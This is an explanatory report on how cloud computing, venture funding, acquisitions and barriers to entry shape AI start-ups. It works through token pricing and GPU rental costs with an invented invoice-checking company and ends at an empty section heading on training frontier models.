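# Cloud computing, start-up acquisitions and barriers to entry in AI

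## What do starting, funding and selling an AI company involve?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet. Amazon began renting out computing in small amounts in 2006, and Google and Microsoft now compete with it as cloud providers. Their customers include start-ups, which are young companies built to grow fast that usually rely on outside investors' money before they make a profit. A start-up that wants to work with AI can rent machines by the hour, get much of its software for free and download a capable model from the internet. This should make the AI business easier to enter.

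Large established digital firms, or incumbents, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, absorb many promising AI start-ups. An incumbent may buy the company, or hire its leading staff and license what they built. Economists disagree about how the prospect of such a sale affects founders. It may encourage more people to start companies, but it may also push them towards products that an incumbent would like to own. The effects differ between companies that use AI models and companies that train them, because training a leading model costs far more.

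### From founding to exit

Waybill is an invented start-up whose two founders write a program that reads freight invoices and flags overcharges. They pay another company a small fee for each invoice its model reads, rather than training their own. They live on savings for some months, but then they need to hire, so they turn to venture capital, which is money that a fund invests in start-ups in return for shares. The fund has raised that money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, who expect it back with a profit.

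Start-ups raise money in rounds. In the first half of 2026, the median US seed round, the first substantial one, was $3.0 million, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). The median Series A, the next round, was $19.4 million, and the median valuation before that investment was $64.0 million. Suppose Waybill matches these medians and its seed investors get a fifth of the company. The Series A investors then hold 19.4/(64.0 + 19.4), or about 23%. Everyone else's share shrinks in proportion, to 15% for the seed investors and 61% for the founders (leaving out any shares for employees).

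Waybill pays no dividends and its shares have no public market, so investors and founders have to wait for an exit, when they turn their shares into money, usually through a sale of the company or a stock-market listing. If a larger firm buys Waybill for $300 million, the seed investors receive about $46 million for their $3 million. If Waybill fails, they receive nothing. A fund that made ten $3 million investments, lost everything on seven, got its money back on two and had one succeed like Waybill would turn $30 million into $52 million. If that one had failed too, the fund would have $6 million left.

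Most exits are sales. NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026) counted 1,463 exits of US venture-backed companies in 2025, of which 1,396 were sales and 49 were listings. The companies that listed had taken a median of 7.85 years from their first venture funding, the longest on record. Sales totalled $109.0 billion and listings $105.2 billion, but fewer than one buyer in seven disclosed a price, so the true total for sales is higher. Investors can also sell shares privately to one another before any exit. That market came to an estimated $106.3 billion in 2025, but 86.4% of the trading was in 20 start-ups, so it would not help Waybill's shareholders.

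Exits matter to future founders because the proceeds go back to the funds' backers, who put them into new funds. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) reports that from 2022 to 2024 backers received $322 billion less than they paid in, and that in 2025 US venture funds raised only $67 billion, the least in nine years. NVCA is the industry's trade body and lobbies for fewer obstacles to mergers, so it has a stake in describing exits as scarce, but the counts support that description. In the third quarter of 2026 only 18 companies listed, according to NVCA (2026), while 992 private companies worth $1 billion or more, with a combined value of $5.7 trillion, had yet to exit.

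A sale can take several forms. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer takes over the whole company, including its product and customers, and usually plans to use them. In an acquihire, the buyer buys the company mainly for its staff. In a reverse acquihire, a large firm hires the start-up's leading staff and licenses its technology, but the start-up stays legally independent.

### Barriers to entry and kinds of cost

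Joe Bain, the economist who coined the term "barrier to entry" in 1956, later defined it as any disadvantage that potential entrants have compared with established firms. In 1968 George Stigler defined it more narrowly, as a cost that a newcomer must bear and firms already in the industry do not. A US government note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005) sets out both definitions and reports that American courts have mostly leaned towards Bain's. A market can have a barrier under one definition but not the other. Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, points out that if an established firm must spend a million dollars a year on its reputation and a newcomer could do the same, there is no barrier in Stigler's sense. But Bain counted large capital requirements as a barrier even where every firm faces them.

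Much of the disagreement is over what kind of cost is involved. A variable cost rises with output, like the fee Waybill pays for each invoice. A fixed cost, such as an office lease, stays the same however much the company sells. A sunk cost is money the company cannot get back if it gives up. The money spent on six months of programming is entirely sunk if nobody wants the program, but the company can recover some of what it spent on desks by selling them.

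Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, uses a small model to show why the last kind matters most. A monopolist faces possible entrants in a market where demand is Q = 1 − P and production costs nothing. Each entrant must first sink a sum F. After entry, the firms choose how much to sell, and N entrants can all make a profit only if F is below 1/(N+2)². One firm will enter if F is below 1/9, and two will if it is below 1/16. The sum the monopolist paid to enter is not in the formula because it has already been spent and can't be recovered.

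Two examples show how far this departs from Stigler. If the monopolist paid 0.12 and each newcomer must pay the same, Stigler would find no barrier, yet nobody enters and the price stays at the monopoly level of 0.50. If the monopolist instead paid 0.01 and newcomers must pay 0.03, three firms enter and the price falls to 0.20, even though Stigler would find a barrier.

The first case resembles training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. A company that trained one last year may have paid as much as a newcomer would pay now, but only the newcomer can still decide not to spend the money. Both Bain's and Stigler's cases fit a definition of a barrier to entry as a cost or disadvantage that a newcomer faces and an established firm does not, or no longer does.

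Competition authorities reason in much the same way. When US agencies concluded that a merger would not attract new competitors, the factor they most often found important was sunk cost, according to the note to the OECD. They weighed it against the likely returns, so even a small sunk cost could keep firms out if those returns were low. In 2002 they did not object when Playbill bought assets of Stagebill, another publisher of theatre programmes, because a new rival would have had almost no sunk costs. Carlton points out that a barrier that lasts many years can matter as much in practice as a permanent one, and he thinks it more useful to ask how fast entry would bring prices down than whether a barrier exists.

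### What renting a server changes

Before 2006, getting a first software product to customers could cost millions of dollars, part of which went on machines, according to Tuck School of Business' *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*. Suppose a server costs $200,000 and can be resold for $120,000 six months later, while a cloud provider rents out the same machine for $15 an hour. Waybill's founders need 1,000 hours on it to find out whether their idea works. If the idea fails, they lose $80,000 by buying but only $15,000 by renting, or $1,500 if they see the problem after 100 hours. They can't recover rent they have already paid, but renting turns a sunk cost into a variable one because they commit to nothing in advance.

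Renting is most valuable to a company that does not yet know whether it has a product. Renting the server day and night costs about $131,000 a year, so the total rent exceeds the purchase price after about eighteen months, not counting the owner's bills for power and upkeep. The advantage also depends on the contract. If a company commits to years of minimum spending with a cloud provider, it has a fixed cost again, and that cost is sunk if the company cannot cancel.

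A second model by Schmalensee shows how the change could affect a whole market. Many small firms consider entering. Each pays a fixed cost, learns only afterwards how cheaply it can produce, and then decides whether to continue. Suppose the cost of producing a unit is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1, and the fixed cost is 20 cents a unit. If a firm that quits recovers the whole 20 cents, firms keep entering until the price has fallen to 20 cents. If it recovers nothing, entry stops when the price is still about 63 cents, because the possible profit has to make up for the risk of losing the fixed cost. Schmalensee would not call this an antitrust barrier, since the established firms could not hold the price above 63 cents even if they all merged, but whether the fixed cost can be recovered still matters to a founder deciding whether to start.

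### The layers of the AI industry

The AI industry has four layers, and companies in each buy from those below them. Chip designers such as Nvidia supply the processors. Cloud providers fill data centres with these processors and rent out the computing power. Model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train models and then to run them in response to customers' requests, which is called inference. Application companies such as Waybill build products on top of the models. A few incumbents work in all four layers. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing power, trains its Gemini models and uses them in its search engine.

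Start-ups have found exits in every layer. PitchBook-NVCA reports that the chip company Cerebras listed at $34.3 billion in 2026, although its shares soon fell below the offer price. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, listed at $17.1 billion in 2025. In 2026 the rocket company SpaceX took over the model developer xAI in a $250 billion deal. Elon Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX also announced that year that it would pay $60 billion for Cursor, a four-year-old maker of coding software.

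Starting a company that builds AI applications is far easier than starting one that develops models or runs data centres. AI coding tools speed up the writing of software, and founders can use existing models instead of paying to train their own. PitchBook-NVCA estimate that 5,674 US companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, which put the year on course for a record, but that figure covers every industry and is only a rough guide to entry in AI. Over the same six months, rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of the money invested. Anthropic's second-quarter round was $65 billion, about 20,000 times Waybill's seed round, though $15 billion of it had been promised earlier. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology firms, cites an upfront cost of up to $1.4 billion for a 100-megawatt data centre.

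Investors have put most of their AI money into chips, cloud and models, and comparatively little into applications. Some of this money returns to the investor, as when a cloud provider invests billions in a model company that commits much of the sum to renting the provider's computers. NVCA cites industry estimates that such arrangements make up as much as 30% of AI deal value, so the totals overstate how much new money reaches the industry.

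### Two views of rented computing

Both positions below accept that a small company can rent what it needs to start. They address two questions a founder has to think about: how much it costs to enter the market, and who keeps the money afterwards.

*Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (Varian, 2019) is an early argument that rented machine learning helps small firms enter the market. Hal Varian was chief economist at Google, which sells cloud services. He noted that universities and technology companies were giving away training data and algorithms, and that cloud providers charged little for computing time. Cloud providers also sold finished services, such as image recognition at a tenth of a cent per picture, so customers did not have to develop their own. In Varian's example, a garage would like to greet returning drivers by name, using their number plates.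 Only a large chain could afford to write the software, but once somebody sells it as a cheap phone app, any garage can have it, which lowers the smallest size at which a firm can operate efficiently. Start-ups can also buy in accounting, marketing and customer support, and Varian expected more entry and innovation as a result. He thought that small and medium-sized applications could move between cloud providers fairly easily, though large customised ones might not, and that the main shortage was of skilled people. His examples, such as sorting photographs of dogs by breed, are much less demanding than training a frontier model.

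The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that cloud owners profit whichever AI companies win. When Waybill's customers upload an invoice, Waybill pays the model company, which pays for the computing. If computing stays scarce, the firms that own it control the supply. If models become more efficient, each answer costs the cloud owners less to deliver and people ask for more of them, so the institute did not expect the cheap models of the Chinese company DeepSeek to weaken the cloud owners' position. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own the software, shops and search pages through which AI products reach their users. Partnerships make model companies still more dependent on them. OpenAI got computing from Microsoft at a fraction of the usual cost, and in return agreed to spend billions of dollars on cloud services and give up a share of its revenue. Even CoreWeave, a new cloud company, depended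 almost entirely on large technology firms for its business. Model companies have still become valuable, and investors priced Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026. The institute also claimed that the cloud owners would benefit even in a slump, but this claim is weaker than its others because, as it concedes, data centres built for AI chips are harder to reuse for ordinary computing.

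## Did rented computing help start-ups before generative AI?

Varian expected cheap rented computing to bring more new firms and more innovation. Economists have since tested this on data from 2002 to 2021, almost all of it from before companies could rent a language model. They found that renting helped young and small firms more than older and larger ones, mainly by making it cheap to test an idea. Investors responded by backing more companies, including riskier ones.

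In all of this research, companies chose whether to rent computing, and those that did may already have been better run or growing faster. In a simple comparison with other companies, these existing differences would look like effects of the cloud. Most of the researchers therefore looked for something outside a company's control that made renting more attractive to some companies than to others, such as the date Amazon opened its service or the distance to the nearest telephone exchange.

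### Cheaper tests and riskier bets

Amazon opened its storage service in the spring of 2006 and its computing service that autumn. It had developed the technology for its own shop, and neither founders nor investors expected the launch. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, treat the launch as a natural experiment, using data on 8,961 US start-ups that raised a first early-stage round of venture capital between 2002 and 2010.

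Ewens and colleagues identified the industries that Amazon's service affected by searching company descriptions for the words "online", "e-commerce", "hosting" and "web". In consumer information services, 53% of the descriptions from before 2006 contained at least one of these words, while in biopharmaceuticals none did. They put eight industries, including software, retail and travel, in the affected group and used the rest, such as semiconductors, medical devices and energy, as a comparison. They sorted whole industries rather than single companies because a company's decision to build an online product may itself depend on how cheap servers are. They then subtracted the comparison group's change in funding after 2005 from the affected group's change, a method called difference-in-differences. If first rounds had shrunk by 5% in the comparison group and 25% in the affected group, they would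 have estimated the effect of the cloud at about 20 percentage points.

The sorting is rough. Only 7% of descriptions in software, by far the largest affected industry before 2006, contained one of the words, compared with 3% in electronics and computer hardware. Many companies in the affected group probably gained little from Amazon's service, so the estimates are more likely too low than too high.

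First funding rounds in the affected industries shrank by 15% to 27% relative to those in other industries, a difference of $670,000 to $1.3 million. Among start-ups that survived at least three years, the total raised was about 20% lower after one year, 10% lower after two and no different after three. Founders could put off spending until they knew more, but the cloud did not make a company cheaper to run at full size. Dropbox, a file-storage company founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's computers until 2015 and then moved them to its own machines to save money.

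Cheaper tests also changed which companies investors would fund. In the affected industries, the number of start-ups raising a first round rose from about 375 a year before 2006 to more than 700 a year afterwards. In the comparison industries it rose from about 350 to 450. An example in the paper explains what kind of company the extra ones might be. Suppose a start-up needs $4 million to test its idea. If the test succeeds, it needs another $10 million and then has a 40% chance of being worth $100 million. A start-up that has passed the test is therefore worth $40 million minus $10 million, or $30 million, to an investor. In general, an investor who wants to break even will pay for the test only if

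p ≥ X / (qV − Y)

where p is the chance that the test succeeds, X is what the test costs, Y is the later investment, q is the chance of success after that and V is the value of a success. In the example p must be at least 4/30, or 13%. If renting servers cuts the cost of the test to $2 million, 7% is enough. An idea with a one-in-ten chance of passing then becomes worth funding, although nine out of ten such companies will fail the test.

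Lower testing costs also lead to what investors call "spray and pray", putting a little money into many start-ups, giving each little attention and dropping most after the first round. A fund can use $40 million to test ten start-ups at $4 million each or twenty at $2 million, but its partners do not have twice as many hours to advise founders. Among investors already active before 2006, the chance of taking a board seat in a first round fell by 21%, although records of board membership are patchy.

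Investors also backed less experienced people. Founding teams in the affected industries became about two years (5%) younger and 4 percentage points less likely to include someone who had started a company before. The founders who most needed advice were therefore getting less of it from their investors. Ewens and colleagues think this helps explain the spread of accelerators, which coach groups of new start-ups through a fixed programme. The first, Y Combinator, opened in 2005, and by the time of the paper, estimates of how many existed ranged from 300 to more than 2,000.

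If the extra companies were riskier rather than simply worse, those that passed the test should have gained more value between rounds. In the example, a start-up with a one-in-ten chance is worth $3 million to an investor just after the first round and $30 million once it has passed, a tenfold rise. If its chance had been one in five, its value would have risen only fivefold. In the affected industries, the rise in value from the first round to the second grew by about 20% relative to the comparison group. This supports the idea that the extra companies were riskier, but the rise could be calculated for only 1,066 start-ups.

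The evidence on failure is more limited. Failures rose by about 5 percentage points among start-ups backed by investors active before 2006, but the rise across all investors was about 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Several checks support the link to Amazon. The effects faded when the authors tested false launch dates a year earlier or later, and the main results held when they excluded makers of phone apps and the crisis year of 2009. Free open-source software was spreading at the same time, and the authors accept that it may have contributed. Some of the fall in round size may also reflect a change in the kind of company that got funded, rather than savings for companies of the same kind. The data also include only start-ups that raised venture capital, so they miss founders who no longer needed it.

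### Survival and growth

About half of young US businesses fail within five years, so renting computing could first help them survive. *Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2025) uses confidential US Census data to follow more than 26,000 manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. Of its roughly 240,000 yearly records, more than 41,000 came from plants no more than five years old. Some of these plants belonged to start-ups and others were new sites of existing firms. The paper compares plants' spending on IT services from outside suppliers with their investment in IT they owned.

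Renting computing services raised a young plant's chance of survival, while owning IT lowered it. But among the young plants that survived, those that owned more IT were more productive. Anyone who studied only the survivors would conclude that a new plant should buy its own computers, because they would miss the plants that bought computers and then closed.

The result fits the distinction between sunk and variable costs. Personal computers lose about 35% of their value each year, against 14% for medical equipment, so a plant that misjudges its market can recover little by selling them. Jin and McElheran found more support for uncertainty than for small size or lack of money as the reason young plants gained from renting. New plants of established firms, which can usually draw on the parent's funds, gained from renting only when they opened in an industry that was new to the firm. Older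 plants in uncertain markets also gained. For most plants, though, the advantage of renting faded quickly after the first five years, while owned IT became more useful until a plant was about 18 to 20 years old.

The Census figures combine the cloud with other outside IT services, so they don't isolate the cloud's effect. The timing is some indirect evidence that the cloud helped. Young plants' gains from rented IT appeared only after 2009, around the time cloud services became good enough for ordinary businesses, while their gains from owned IT changed little throughout the period.

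In *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis measured cloud use directly, using questions that Britain's statistical office asked firms in 2013 and 2015. They linked the answers to records of jobs and sales for 8,251 firms, with 2008 as the starting point. Because firms choose whether to use the cloud, they needed an instrument, which is an outside influence that makes a firm more likely to use the cloud but affects its growth in no other way.

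The instrument was fibre broadband. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers fitted about 30% of Britain's telephone exchanges for fibre. This made uploading much faster, which matters to firms that use the cloud because they upload a lot of data. Speed fell with the length of the cable, from about 80 megabits per second at 200 metres to only 17 at 2,000 metres. Beyond about a kilometre, fibre was hardly faster than the older technology.

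The study compares similar firms at different distances from the same upgraded exchange, such as 300 and 1,500 metres. The nearer firm gets the fast connection and becomes more likely to use the cloud. Neither firm chose its address for the fibre, since some exchange sites date from the nineteenth century and the study excludes firms that moved or that were founded after the programme was announced. If the nearer firm then grows faster, and nearness makes no such difference around exchanges without fibre, the study attributes the extra growth to the cloud.

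Using the cloud added 14.3% a year to jobs and 15.9% a year to sales over seven years at firms that were ten years old or younger in 2008. Compounded over seven years, 14.3% means about two and a half times as many jobs, but the average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, and the margin of error on the yearly jobs figure runs from about 5% to 25%. For older firms, neither effect was distinguishable from zero, though they closed more of their sites and opened fewer new ones.

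The estimate of 14.3% annual job growth may be high. A simple comparison of young firms with and without the cloud gives about 5% a year. If firms that were already growing were more likely to adopt the cloud, using the instrument should have lowered that figure, but it nearly tripled it. DeStefano and colleagues suggest that the firms that adopted the cloud because of fibre had the most to gain from it. If so, the estimate does not apply to young firms in general. Their productivity results are harder to accept. If jobs grew by 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9%, sales per worker should have grown by about 1.4%, but the separate estimate for sales per worker is equivalent to 12.6%.

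Fast broadband could also have helped firms in ways unrelated to the cloud. The authors found little sign that fibre led firms to sell more online, give more staff computers or adopt planning software. Firms more than a kilometre from an upgraded exchange did not add jobs any faster, so the effect seems to come from the fast connection rather than from being in an area that got fibre. Young firms may still have used fast uploads for something else that the survey did not cover.

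In the same study, firms that adopted the cloud cut their own IT investment per employee by 42%, but the drop came from older firms. Young firms showed no significant change. They may have used the cloud for things they would otherwise have gone without, whereas the usual account is that it replaces servers they would have bought.

Young firms also tend to be small, so it is unclear whether age or size matters. Caldarola and Fontanelli (2025), in *Scaling up to the cloud*, looked at size, using surveys of French firms with ten or more employees in 2015, 2017 and 2019. They used lightning as the outside influence on cloud use. Lightning damages equipment and interrupts broadband, so good connections are less worthwhile to build where it strikes often. Using the cloud raised sales growth over five years by about 6% on average. The gain was about 4 percentage points smaller for a firm with ten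 times the sales of another.

Caldarola and Fontanelli found that age made no difference once they had allowed for size. The average firm in their French data was around 30 years old, so the data are poorly suited to detecting an advantage for young firms, and the finding may not contradict the British result. The surveys also did not record when a firm began to use the cloud, so some of the growth may have come first, though the results were similar when Caldarola and Fontanelli measured cloud use at the start of the growth period. Lightning is a less precise instrument than cable length because it could also hold back other digital technology, and they could adjust for this only with figures such as the share of IT staff.

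If small firms gain more from the cloud, large ones should lose some market share. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the squares, so that a monopoly scores highest. Between 2015 and 2019, the share of surveyed French firms that used the cloud rose from 26% to 40%. Caldarola and Fontanelli estimate that a rise of that size is associated with a concentration score about 2% lower. This is a correlation across 174 yearly observations of whole industries, and they doubt that the cloud alone could reverse the trend towards greater concentration. The result still differs from most research on earlier information technology, which found that the technology favoured large firms.

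### What the start-ups built

Renting servers makes it cheaper to test a website but does little to cut the cost of testing a new drug. Ewens and colleagues find that the share of newly funded US start-ups in industries where rented computing lowered costs rose from about 52% to 61% after 2006. They conclude that venture capital moved towards ideas that investors can test quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies such as cancer treatments and renewable energy, where early tests cost more and investors learn less from them.

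This was a change in shares, since the number of funded start-ups in other industries also rose and the authors found no sign that new web funds were drawing money away from them. They did not measure how complex any technology was, so that part of the argument rests more on their model than on their data. Investors prefer cheap tests because of their own costs, which is separate from any effect that the hope of selling the company has on what founders choose to build.

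Renting might also make start-ups more alike, because most of them rent from the same few companies. *Outsourcing IT and Technological Differentiation* (Impink, 2022) tracks 3,434 start-ups founded between 2012 and 2021 whose product was an app. A data service that scans websites listed the software each start-up used each year. Impink then scored every pair of start-ups from 0 (exactly the same tools) to 1 (none in common), and compared the scores before and after a start-up moved to a cloud platform.

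After the move, start-ups' development tools, which programmers use to write, test and update an app, became more alike. Their variety score fell by 0.028, against an average of 0.78. Start-ups' data tools, which analyse visitors or compare two versions of a page, became more varied, and their score rose by 0.087, against an average of 0.66. The first change is small to moderate relative to the usual spread between start-ups, and the second is larger.

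Impink explains the difference by how closely the tools have to fit together. Development tools must work with one another and with the provider's platform, or the app breaks, but a start-up can add or remove a data tool without changing the rest. Programmers who accept the standard development tools save time, which they can spend learning about their customers. The smaller start-ups standardised their development tools first and varied their data tools in the following period, which fits this explanation. Start-ups that did both also tended to raise more money, but investors may have been responding to something else about them.

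The evidence about the products is limited. Impink compared the short descriptions that start-ups publish of what they sell and found that these became slightly more distinctive after the move, but only 193 companies had changed their description. The evidence of cause and effect is also weak. In 2015 Google released TensorFlow, free software for training neural networks, which made the cloud more useful to AI start-ups, and Impink uses this as an instrument. But the start-ups counted as benefiting are those that joined Google's platform in 2016 or Amazon's in 2017, so this supposedly outside influence partly reflects the start-ups' own choice, which it is meant to explain. Other statistical methods gave results in the same direction, though one gave effects about 40% smaller.

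Impink also interviewed fifteen founders, all of whom used a cloud platform. Many had chosen theirs because of a large introductory discount. Several said they could not change provider without rebuilding their whole product. Renting spared them the cost of buying servers, but adapting an app to one provider's platform was also a sunk cost.

### From web software and factories to AI

The French surveys asked what kind of cloud service each firm bought, which matters here because AI companies mostly rent computing power. Firms that bought storage or office software tended to grow faster, but firms that rented computing power did not, and only software helped small firms more than large ones. The measured gains therefore came from services that have little to do with training or running AI models. The results do not rule out a benefit to start-ups from rented computing power, because fewer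 than a third of cloud users rented any in 2019, when the surveys end, and the study excluded computer programming and information services, the industries to which most AI start-ups would belong.

Impink's sample is closer to AI, since about 38% of the start-ups described their product as using it. The pattern of similar development tools and varied data tools held among these start-ups too. For most of the period, though, an AI start-up usually had to train its own model, often a small one, on data it had collected. A company that now sends its customers' requests to somebody else's model may have less reason to invest in unusual data. In the British study, young firms in research-intensive industries gained about twice as many jobs from the cloud as other young firms, 20.3% a year against 9.5%. AI companies also do a lot of research, but the data don't show whether the same would apply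 to them.

The finding about uncertainty should apply best to companies like Waybill. Its founders do not know whether freight companies will pay for their program, but they can find out for little money by renting both servers and a model. Founders of web companies were in much the same position in 2007, and the low cost of testing an idea should again lead investors to back more start-ups with less money each. The comparison is weaker once customers arrive, because Waybill pays for every invoice the model reads, while a website can serve one more visitor for almost nothing.

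Companies that train frontier models have more in common with the drug developers in Ewens and colleagues' comparison group, because the test is expensive. In their example, a start-up that passes its test is worth $30 million to an investor. If the test were a training run that cost $40 million, no investor would pay for it even if success were certain, so the potential payoff would have to be far larger. Renting processors saves the company from buying them, and it can stop a run that is going badly. But it has to pay for a long run before it knows how good the finished model is, and it cannot recover the rent if the model disappoints.

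## What can a small AI company afford to build on rented computing?

Computing for a first attempt would cost a few hundred dollars if Waybill's founders kept paying another company for each request. It would cost a few thousand if they downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run, and adapted it to freight invoices, and up to hundreds of millions if they tried to train a frontier model of their own.

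### Paying for each request

Model companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose Waybill sends 3,500 tokens with each invoice and gets 500 back. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the firm was paying about $5 per million tokens on average for its own work early that year. At that price, each invoice costs Waybill 2 cents. Trying the program on 10,000 old invoices costs $200, which the founders could put on a credit card. A million invoices a month would cost $20,000, but if customers pay 10 cents per invoice, Waybill has $80,000 left for everything else.

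Three years earlier Waybill would have lost money on every invoice. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens sent and $60 per million returned, or 13.5 cents an invoice. By July 2024 it was selling GPT-4o mini, a small model that users in blind comparisons preferred to the original GPT-4, for $0.15 and $0.60, or less than a tenth of a cent an invoice. The best models never became that cheap. GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10 when it came out in August 2025, or about 0.9 cents an invoice. The price of any given level of ability has therefore fallen much more than the price of the best models, which many customers still choose to pay.

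Token prices were still falling in late 2026 while chip rents were rising, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a report on Nvidia's November results call. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the cost of a token had fallen by nearly 60% since May, but the figure is uncertain because the source is an automated news bulletin. Tokens can get cheaper while chip rents rise if each chip does more work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which implies that each unit of computing did nearly twice as much work.

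### Adapting an open-weight model

A company that trains or adapts a model can estimate its computing bill with one formula:

training cost = operations ÷ (effective operations per second per chip × 3,600) × rental price per chip-hour

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. "Effective" means the speed a chip reaches in a real training run. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, can in theory do nearly 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4×10^14 is more realistic. At that speed, it does 1.44×10^18 operations an hour.

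By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. Waybill would therefore need about 10^21 operations to train an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. This is a generous estimate, because that many tokens would fill 5 million invoices, more than a young company is likely to have. The job takes 694 chip-hours, or three and a half days on a server with eight chips. It costs about $1,700 at an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, or about $2,050 at $2.95, the H100 price for 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

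The first attempt will probably disappoint, and ten attempts cost $20,000. Somebody also has to collect the invoices, correct the labels and check the results. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one H100, which costs about $26,000 a year to rent around the clock. If paying per request costs 2 cents an invoice, Waybill would save money on computing by running its own model once it handled more than about 1.3 million invoices a year. But if it has to hire an engineer at $200,000 a year to look after the model, the threshold rises to about 11 million invoices, and to about 28 million if token prices then fall by 60%. Because the engineer costs a company of this size far more than the chips, a founder would need some reason besides saving on computing to adapt a model, such as better accuracy or keeping customers' data in-house.

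### What a chip costs to rent

The price of renting an H100 fell for about two years and then rose. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of average prices across large cloud providers, smaller ones and marketplaces. The average was $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, during an earlier shortage, $3.91 at the end of 2024 and $2.79 by July 2025. One-year contracts were much cheaper, and their typical range fell from $2.70–3.40 an hour in early 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025.

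The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to a SemiAnalysis survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Most people in the market had expected older chips to keep getting cheaper as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. But AI coding agents, image and video generators, and open-weight models increased demand sharply, and memory chips became so expensive that some cloud operators delayed or gave up building new capacity.

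The average price hardly moved during this shortage because providers seldom change their posted hourly rates. In March 2026 it was $2.80, almost the same as the previous summer. Providers ran out instead, and from February to April no H100s were available by the hour. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s, a modest order, had none at all, and some large ones had stopped renting out single servers. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis brokers some of these deals and sells data on the market, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but its figures draw on transactions as well as opinions.

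Start-ups also had trouble at the biggest cloud providers. In The Information's *Nobody is Immune From the Nvidia GPU Crunch*, Catherine Perloff reported that some could not get Nvidia chips from Amazon, or were offered them only in packages they could not afford. An Nvidia representative advised one small company to rent spare chips from a facility linked to the Qatari government.

Chips to rent remained scarce into the autumn. Renting an H100 on the trading platform Ornn cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month before, according to Jung's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October, as Scott (2026) reported in Foreign Policy Journal. By mid-October, completed rentals from smaller cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according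 to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These figures and Ornn's measure different things, so the apparent fall since September may not be real.

It is too early to say that the shortage is over, although the first signs of a surplus appeared in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 and that Anthropic had handed back chips. But according to EconoTimes, only one of four Nvidia chips, the B300, became cheaper in the week to 28 November, while the price of the H200 rose by 14.7%.

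At any one time, the choice of provider affects the cost about as much as three years of price changes. In October 2026 the cheapest H100 in *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, cost $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai. Amazon charged $5.97 for reserved blocks of time, and Microsoft charged $6.98. The table applies the formula to several of these prices, keeping the effective speed at 4×10^14.

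| H100 price per hour | 10^21 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| $1.49 (cheapest marketplace, October 2026) | $1,030 | $103 million |
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $1,180 | $118 million |
| $2.50 (illustration) | $1,740 | $174 million |
| $2.95 (28 November 2026) | $2,050 | $205 million |
| $5.97 (Amazon, October 2026) | $4,150 | $415 million |
| $6.62 (average, second half of 2023) | $4,600 | $460 million |

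Newer chips do not necessarily make training cheaper. On 28 November a B200, a Blackwell chip, cost $9.52 an hour, so it would have needed an effective speed of about 1.3×10^15 operations a second to train as cheaply as the H100. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still be the best value for training, which helps explain why a chip from 2022 is in such demand.

The prices in the table are all manageable for a company adapting a model, but availability is a bigger problem. Waybill needs a server for three and a half days. If no provider will rent one by the hour and it has to take a one-year contract at $2.35, it will owe about $165,000, usually with a quarter due in advance. In a shortage, providers can insist on such commitments, which turn the rent back into a fixed cost. SemiAnalysis found that smaller AI companies, which had typically signed for one to three years, were starting to sign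 for more than four and to pay over 20% up front.

Some small AI companies may have committed to renting more computing than they need. Brokers told The Information that AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass rented servers on to others (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). A company that can sublet its servers recovers part of the cost, but it is most likely to have spare servers when other companies do too and rents are falling. Some start-ups that rent computing to resell it have begun to buy their own chips because they can't find enough to rent, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Buying leaves them with even less flexibility than renting.

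### Training a frontier model

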